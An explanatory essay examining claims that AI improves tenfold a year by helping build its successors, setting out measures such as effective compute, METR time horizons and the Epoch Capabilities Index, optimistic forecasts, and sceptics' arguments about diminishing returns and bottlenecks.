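# Can AI models become ten times better every year by helping to build their successors?

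## What "ten times better in a year" can mean

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer *trains* it by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting those numbers to improve the output. Finished models now help developers build the next ones by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Some AI company leaders and investors say that AI gets about ten times better every year, and that models working on their successors will maintain or increase that pace.

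"Ten times better" could mean a tenfold increase in the computing effort that goes into a model, the quality of the result, or the speed of progress across the field. The evidence differs for each, and quality has no obvious unit.

### What goes into a model

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. Developers raise it by buying more chips or better ones, or by running them for longer. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how far each operation goes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a lab finds methods that reach the same result with a third of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. As a simple illustration they take GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in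 2019. The training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did shrank by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year. (A different fixed level could give a different figure, since some improvements pay off mainly in large models.)

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and its successor a year later with 4 × 10²⁵, and during that year the lab's researchers find methods that need only 40% of the operations for any given result. Training compute has grown fourfold, algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold (1 divided by 0.4), and effective compute tenfold. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods and 10²⁶ operations. A lab that got no new chips would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to achieve the same increase.

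### Self-improvement and self-sustaining acceleration

AI's help with research mainly affects the second factor. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI finds better training methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency, and this leads to more capable AI. *Recursive self-improvement* here means this loop, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more.

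Authors use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, though. A loose definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology people have ever had. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term strictly, only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". So two people can agree on all the facts and still differ on whether recursive self-improvement has started.

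*Self-sustaining acceleration* requires more than the loop itself, because progress must keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. A lab that doubles its staff and chips every year may well move faster each year, but that acceleration comes at least partly from the added staff and chips. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is unquestionable, because new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or some input that AI can't supply may slow the rest of the research.

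An *elasticity* measures how strongly one link in the loop drives the next. It is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other things held fixed. If 1% more research labour brings 0.5% more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity is 0.5. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. *Experiment compute* is the computing power a lab spends on testing ideas, as opposed to the final training run of a product. Uplift can easily grow faster than experiment compute, so a researcher with an uplift of four may write four times as many experiments and then have to wait for chips to run them on.

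### Doubling times and yearly factors

Researchers usually report exponential growth as a doubling time. A year holds 12/*d* doublings if each takes *d* months, so the growth factor over a year is

$$2^{12/d}$$

Setting this to ten and solving for *d* gives 12/log₂10, or about 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2× | 8× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× |
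| 6 months | 4× | 64× |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1,000× |
| 3 months | 16× | 4,096× |

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to the yearly factor. Anthropic, for example, says the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every four months lately, and doubled every seven months before that. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth in a year, while a seven-month doubling time means a little over threefold.

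### The time horizon

That "length of tasks" is the *time horizon*, a measure devised by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It measures what a model can do by how long the same tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each was completed successfully.

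To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of the data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.

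The last step is a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. METR (2026) gives the formula as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For a hypothetical model with *h* of one hour and *β* of 1, the formula with natural logarithms simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*), which gives the model an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

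A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between tasks, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. METR looked at how an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons can also be very different for other kinds of work. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

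Individual horizons are also imprecise. The same author gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Growth rates are much more reliable, because if METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also the better engineers, a possible bias that has not been tested.

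METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its 228-task collection. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most other measurements of AI start from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and a few years later, or sometimes a few months, new models all score near the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The ECI uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

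The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. If enough students sat both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second was, and that links students who took only one of the two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same logic with this formula:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

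*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, *α* is the benchmark's slope, and *σ* is the same S-shaped curve as before. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore lift a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute.

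### Why ten times the score means nothing

Only the difference between *C* and *D* enters the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also changes no predicted score. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how big a point is, and somebody has to choose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gave a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of zero. On that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 or 1.97 depending on the version. Epoch AI's public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

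GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, which would make GPT-5 1.15 times as good. The older numbers would make it 1.35 to 1.46 times as good. Subtracting 130 from every score would be just as legitimate, and would make GPT-5 infinitely better. These ratios depend on where someone put the zero, so they don't measure how much better one model is than another, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values on the index are meaningless by themselves.

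Differences fare better, because shifting the scale leaves them alone and stretching it changes them all in proportion. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps between familiar models: OpenAI's o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. Speeds can be compared in the same way, and a year with a 20-point gain saw twice the progress of a year with a 10-point gain. (Even this leans on the assumption that the S-shaped curve is the right one for every benchmark. Another curve that fitted about as well would space the models somewhat differently.)

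The time horizon does have a true zero and a real unit, so a claim of tenfold growth at least makes sense. The two measures largely track each other. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon fits well (R² = 0.85), and on their original scale the conversion is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Under this conversion, a steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year, their estimate at the time, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 every year. The same models' progress can therefore look linear on a chart of capability and steeply exponential on a chart of horizons. On the newer scale, Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Ten times the horizon is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 points. A model that started at 130 would reach 147, which looks like a gain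 of 13%.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is still not a tenfold increase in quality. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Usefulness needn't grow in proportion to the horizon either. The author at METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people more work to fix.

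Counting finished work avoids some of these problems but creates others. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This is a proper ratio, but it compares lines of code, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

### Three readings of the claim

The *input reading* is that effective compute grows tenfold in a year. It is the easiest of the three to state precisely, because effective compute is a count of operations.

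On the *output reading*, a model's measured quality or useful work grows tenfold in a year. This requires a measure with a true zero, such as time horizon or amount of finished work, so the ECI can't be used. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the measure, because it may well be true on some measures and false on others.

On the *pace reading*, one year brings as much progress as ten earlier years did. This compares speeds, so it works even on the ECI, where ten years of 15-point gains would be followed by a gain of 150 points in a single year. AP (2026) reported a much smaller speedup of this kind, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

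For anything that already grows exponentially, the pace reading is a much stronger claim than it sounds. If effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, ten years of progress would multiply it by ten billion. Achieving that in one year would cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 11 days.

Any one of the readings can hold while the other two fail, as three invented cases show.

| Invented case | Effective compute, this year | Time horizon, this year | Speed compared with the past ten years | Reading that holds |
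|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10× | 4× | the same | input |
| B | 4× | 10× | the same | output |
| C | 6.2× | 6.2× | ten times as fast | pace |

In case A, each tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon four times longer, as it did in the previous two years. Case B could occur if models were moving through a range of task lengths where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. A modest gain in ability would then produce a large gain in the horizon. In case C, both quantities had grown by 20% a year for a decade, a factor of 6.2 in total, and then grew by the same factor again in a single year.

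Cases A and B could go on for decades without any acceleration. Case C is an acceleration, but it would count as self-sustaining only if the speed-up would have continued without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

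## The case that AI will improve tenfold a year

### What Musk, Son and Altman said

Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer of the Grok models, called AI's progress "a 10x improvement per year type of thing" on the podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026. He expects it to continue "for the foreseeable future" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

Musk argued briefly that better algorithms alone could get about a hundred times as much intelligence out of a model file of a given size, on the same computer, and that computers are improving too. Dave Blundin, one of the hosts, added that budgets are growing, and Musk concluded that this is why progress is tenfold a year.

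Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, has raised the same figure. According to secondary accounts, Son asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early 2025 whether models improve ten times a year, and Altman answered in terms of IQ and falling cost. (The two spoke on stage in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, but the exchange does not appear in the account that SoftBank (2025) published.)

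In the essay *Three Observations*, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted that February, Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". According to Fortune (2025), he said in July that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold a year for five years. That compounds to a reduction of more than 100,000-fold.

Altman's claim is different from Musk's. It holds if last year's best model costs a tenth as much to run this year, even if nobody has built a better one. It is closest to the input reading, since better algorithms and chips reduce costs, but it concerns the price of running a finished model, not the effort of training a new one.

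Son's own forecasts imply slower growth than the figure he put to Altman. In June 2024 he said AI would be 10,000 times smarter than humans in ten years, according to PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*, and Lee and Hotham (2025) report that he used the same number again in Seoul in December 2025. Starting from an AI as smart as a person, reaching 10,000 in ten years takes growth of about 2.5-fold a year. At tenfold a year it would take four years. (Son did not say what unit "smarter" is in.)

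### Multiplying the inputs

Musk gave no yearly figures for his three factors, but it's easy to see how they combine. Training compute is spending multiplied by computation per dollar, so the growth of effective compute has three factors:

$$g_{\text{effective compute}} = g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{compute per dollar}} \times g_{\text{algorithmic efficiency}}$$

None of the three has to grow very fast. If each rises 2.15-fold in a year, the product is ten.

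The hundredfold potential that Musk sees in algorithms can't be used in this formula, because it is a total and the formula uses yearly rates. If algorithms contributed 2.15-fold a year, they would use up that potential in six years. If they had to supply the whole tenfold improvement each year, they would use it up in two. Musk was also talking about intelligence per gigabyte of model, which needn't grow at the same rate as training efficiency.

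Some people who expect an intelligence explosion use larger numbers. In one version, training compute grows 5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, and improvements made after the main training run add another factor of 3, for a combined 45-fold gain. Developers call this last stage *post-training*, and it includes teaching a model to reason step by step or to use software tools. Researchers express such a gain as a factor by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

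Training compute and algorithmic efficiency alone multiply to 15 in this version, so the input reading would hold without post-training, which is probably the least reliable factor. Some ideas could count towards both algorithmic efficiency and post-training, so multiplying the two could count those ideas twice. A post-training method can also be equivalent to a lot of extra compute on mathematics problems and very little on other tasks. The 5-fold figure for training compute already includes better hardware, so multiplying it by hardware progress would also be double counting.

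A related argument concerns the number of copies of a model that developers can run. If the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold, developers can run 25 times as many copies each year. Ten years of this would multiply the number by about 95 trillion. Once a model can do a human researcher's job, the argument goes, this is like multiplying the number of researchers by 25 every year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Copies can't be treated as researchers before that point, however many there are.

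If computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), growing training compute 5-fold a year would mean multiplying spending by 3.3 every year, or by 37 over three years. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so tenfold growth can last only if better algorithms make up the difference. AI would contribute by helping researchers find those algorithms.

### AI that builds better AI

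In 1965, Good predicted an intelligence explosion that would start with an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so each generation of machines could design a better one.

Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better by some measure, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Improvement would continue forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who developed Good's argument from the 2000s on, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one further fission on average. For AI, the equivalent question is how much further improvement each improvement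 makes possible.

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned this into a condition that researchers can try to estimate. They consider what happens once AI has fully automated the work of improving AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, and that research produces better software. But each improvement takes more effort to find than the last. Progress accelerates if software improves faster than the required research effort grows.

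Eth and Davidson find that this condition likely holds. If it does, the first systems able to automate AI development could lead to dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. The acceleration would sustain itself without more staff or chips. However, they consider fixed computing power a major obstacle, because automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas.

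In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His claim is the pace reading applied to algorithms. He considers possible bottlenecks, including limited experiment compute and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms, and judges that none is sure to slow progress.

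Both arguments start from AI that has already automated the research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that progress can compound before then. They write that most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is very good at this work. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people can choose them while it does almost everything else, so each researcher guides far more work than before.

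Their less conservative reading is that Claude's judgement will improve as well. They looked at 129 moments in real work sessions when an Anthropic researcher had taken a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The sample favours the models, since it contains only moments when the researcher could have chosen better. The models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong.

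Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep setting directions, or AI builds its successors by itself. They think the evidence points to the second. If AI did everything, the supply of compute and the discovery of new efficiencies would determine how fast AI improved. Full automation therefore doesn't imply a tenfold yearly improvement, or any other particular rate.

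Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in his personal newsletter *Import AI 455*, gives odds of over 60% that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028, and says he holds this view reluctantly. He puts the odds at 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means the end of 2027, the two estimates imply a chance of roughly 43% that it happens in 2028, given that it hasn't happened earlier.

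This forecast is about autonomy, and a system could in principle build its successor unaided but slowly. Clark also expects faster progress, and told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further". In June 2026 Son went further, according to Farhath's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026), and said that AI itself would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough.

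### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives the most dramatic recent version of the argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and Cotra infers that AI may be making researchers there about ten times as fast. Better models should speed them up further, which would bring still better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds like this, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

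An invented example shows how a doubled pace could lead there so quickly. Call the amount of progress made in one year at the old pace a "step". Progress now runs at two steps a year. Suppose every further step doubles the pace again. The next step takes six months, the one after it three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. These times add up to one year (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), so the pace would grow without limit as the year ended.

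Obviously nothing physical can do this forever, but it only has to continue until AI reaches superintelligence. What matters more is the assumption that a single step is always enough to double the pace. The outcome changes a lot if each doubling takes more progress than the one before:

| Steps needed for each successive doubling of the pace | Time each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months | unlimited pace within a year |
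| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 months | pace doubles every six months |
| 1, 4, 16, 64 | 6, 12, 24, 48 months | pace keeps rising, but ever more slowly |

With a doubling every six months, the first year brings three steps and the second brings twelve. The pace reading would then come true in the second year, without the runaway growth in the first row. Even in the last row, it would come true in the fourth year. So someone can reject Cotra's extrapolation and still expect one year to bring as much progress as ten earlier ones.

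Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, because automating AI research would "compress so much progress into a single year".

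These forecasts all draw on the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm Cotra's argument. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on that report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. This is unfortunate, because bottlenecks are one of the main factors that would determine which row of the table is closest to reality. Mowshowitz also finds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could get in the way.

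### What ten times the compute buys

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, models would double in intelligence each year, according to a rough rule of thumb from Musk. In a September 2025 interview, a few months before his tenfold claim, he suggested "for argument's sake" that "10x more compute will double the intelligence" (The Singju Post, 2025). *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank has since cited the rule and said that the scaling laws behind it are holding.

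If *C* is compute and *I* is intelligence, in whatever unit Musk has in mind, the rule is

$$\frac{I_2}{I_1} = \left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{\log_{10} 2} \approx \left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{0.301}$$

Tenfold intelligence therefore needs 10^(1/0.301), or about 10^3.32, times the compute, which is roughly 2,100 times. Musk was talking about compute alone, but it seems fair to count better algorithms too and use effective compute for *C*.

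| Growth in effective compute in a year | Growth in "intelligence" under Musk's rule |
|---|---|
| 10× | 2× |
| 15× | 2.3× |
| 45× | 3.1× |
| 2,100× | 10× |

So even if effective compute grew 45-fold in a year, intelligence would grow only about threefold. For intelligence to grow tenfold, effective compute would have to double roughly every 33 days. If training compute grew 5-fold that year, algorithms and post-training would together have to multiply effective compute by 420, instead of by 9 as in the 45-fold case.

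Musk also called the relationship logarithmic, which would be much less favourable. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in compute *adds* a fixed amount of intelligence. Musk's example, a rise in IQ from 100 to 200, fits both rules, but they soon come apart. Further tenfold increases would lead to 400 and 800 if intelligence doubles each time, and to 300 and 400 if it grows logarithmically. Getting from 100 to 1,000 would take a billion times the compute on the logarithmic rule. (IQ is also a bad unit for this, since ratios of IQ scores mean no more than ratios of ECI scores.)

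Musk's two statements contradict each other if both are about quality, but not if "10x" refers to the inputs he was multiplying. In that case, his rule implies that intelligence doubles every year. But in the same January interview, he said he was confident AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Starting with one AI equal to one person in 2026, yearly doubling gives the equivalent of 16 people by 2030, and even tenfold growth gives only 10,000. Developers would have to run an enormous number of copies at once to match eight billion people.

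### Why small gains in ability could be worth much more

I think the best reply for defenders of the claim is that useful work grows much faster than ability. In *Three Observations*, Altman accepts that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he holds that the value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", so modest gains could still pay for huge investments.

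Reliability shows how this could happen. Take a task with many steps in which any mistake ruins the result, and suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. Accuracy on a single step has gone up by less than one percentage point, and the length of task the model can handle has gone up tenfold. (Real tasks are often more forgiving, since a model can notice a mistake and fix it.)

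A model can also become much more useful when it no longer needs close supervision. If a person has to check every result, the model may save little time. A slightly more reliable model that needs checking only once a day might let the same person supervise dozens of copies.

Falling costs also help. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, the same budget buys ten times as much of its work, even if the model gets no better. This counts as ten times the useful work only if there is ten times as much worth doing. Favaro and Clark think there is room for very large gains of this kind. In the future they consider most likely, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Altman said in July 2025 that some programmers already reported being ten times as productive, but this is a self-reported total since AI tools arrived, not the growth in any one year.

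This reply makes the output reading plausible even if Musk's rule is right. It doesn't establish that the yearly factor is ten rather than three or thirty, and the factor will depend on which kind of work one counts. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant work is AI research. If doubling a model's ability made it ten times as useful to the people building its successor, the feedback would be far stronger than Musk's rule suggests. But more output doesn't always mean more finished research. Favaro and Clark report that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

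## The case that progress stays fast without feeding on itself

Many people who doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace agree that it is improving very quickly and already helps its developers. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that believers tend to make together: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these predictions are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. That is a big concession in an argument about whether AI is dangerous, but tenfold improvement every year is a claim about speed, so the sceptical arguments could still count against it.

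The sceptics also dispute different parts of the argument. Ramez Naam, Nathan Lambert and Eryk Salvaggio each give a different reason why AI's help with research might not make progress take off. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan focus mostly on what happens after a lab has built a better model.

### Each advance costs more than the last

Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, is usually optimistic about technology. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". But he argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every stage, and that this would remain true even if AI did all the research.

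His most striking figures come from OpenAI, and concern *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he reports that token use per OpenAI researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the tokens were the only reason for the extra experiments, the elasticity would be

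$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124} \approx 0.10$$

Doubling the tokens would then yield about 7% more experiments, and running ten times as many experiments would take roughly 18 billion times as many tokens.

This probably underrates the agents. A 124-fold increase is much easier from a low starting point, the newer experiments may be larger or better chosen, and many tokens go into code and analysis that don't count as experiments. Still, OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that although agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

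Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Under Musk's logarithmic rule, for example, tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces progress at a constant rate. Naam can therefore accept the input reading, since maintaining the present speed may require growth on that scale.

AI could contribute a lot to research and still only keep the pace constant. Suppose each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, and each new model lets researchers get twice as much done. Advances would arrive at regular intervals, whereas without AI they would come more and more slowly. Naam suspects something like this is happening, and cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace.

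According to a summary by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make the related argument that AI progress has accelerated even though each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Both can be true if spending grows fast enough.

Naam's argument is against the pace reading. It is much weaker against the output reading, because steady gains in ability can still multiply some measures of output every year, as they have with the time horizon.

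People who expect acceleration accept that returns diminish, and Eth and Davidson's condition allows for it. They also argue that soon after AI can do the whole research job, a lab could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

Naam's follow-up essay is mostly about this enormous workforce. He finds that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that these gains may even stop. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. When he extends the curves to a billion agents, the gains those models assume exceed the experimental trend by orders of magnitude. This is a very long extrapolation from limited data, as Naam partly acknowledges, so the size of the gap is weak evidence. The steep fall in returns at small numbers of agents is better evidence.

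Later evidence has weakened one of Naam's arguments. In September, he wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, which Smith summarises as no sign of any acceleration. METR has since found the doubled pace at Anthropic, and guesses that AI caused most of the increase. Smith points out that the report relies on Anthropic's internal capability index and on unpublished data, so outsiders can't check much of it.

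Even if METR is right, a doubled pace is compatible with Naam's main conclusion. A weak feedback loop also produces some speed-up, and he tentatively estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the pace kept doubling while staff, spending and compute grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence against his view. A sustained fall in the cost of each unit of progress would also be hard to reconcile with it.

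### Losses inside the lab

Lambert, a language model researcher, says in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that recursive self-improvement relies on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks friction will break all three assumptions and make progress "more linear than exponential".

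His first friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy has released a tool, autoresearch, that lets them do this. But a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily more useful to people. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimising one metric.

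Lambert also remembers the excitement about "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job. The comparison is limited because an agent can write new code and work out why an experiment failed, and Lambert agrees that language models will achieve more than AutoML did. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that past attempts to have models train new ones brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

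The second friction is that adding agents helps less and less. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share *f* of a job can be split among *N* workers and the rest can't, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Amdahl's law gives the following speed-ups for two invented values of *f*:

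| Agents | 90% of the work can be split | 99% of the work can be split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1× | 3.9× |
| 40 | 8.2× | 29× |
| 400 | 9.8× | 80× |
| No limit | 10× | 100× |

If agents can do 90% of the work in parallel, going from 40 agents to 400 barely helps. But raising that share to 99% raises the maximum speedup tenfold, so the limit depends heavily on whether the share stays at 90%. Lambert expects the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments to remain the final limit. Favaro and Clark's less conservative view is that AI will take over more of the judgement as well, which would remove part of this limit.

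Lambert also wrote that directing 10,000 AI workers at one problem would be nearly impossible. OpenAI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and Smith, introducing Naam's follow-up essay, notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents. This is good evidence against Lambert's claim in mathematics, but weaker evidence against it in building general-purpose AI models, where nobody can check a proposed improvement as definitively as a proof.

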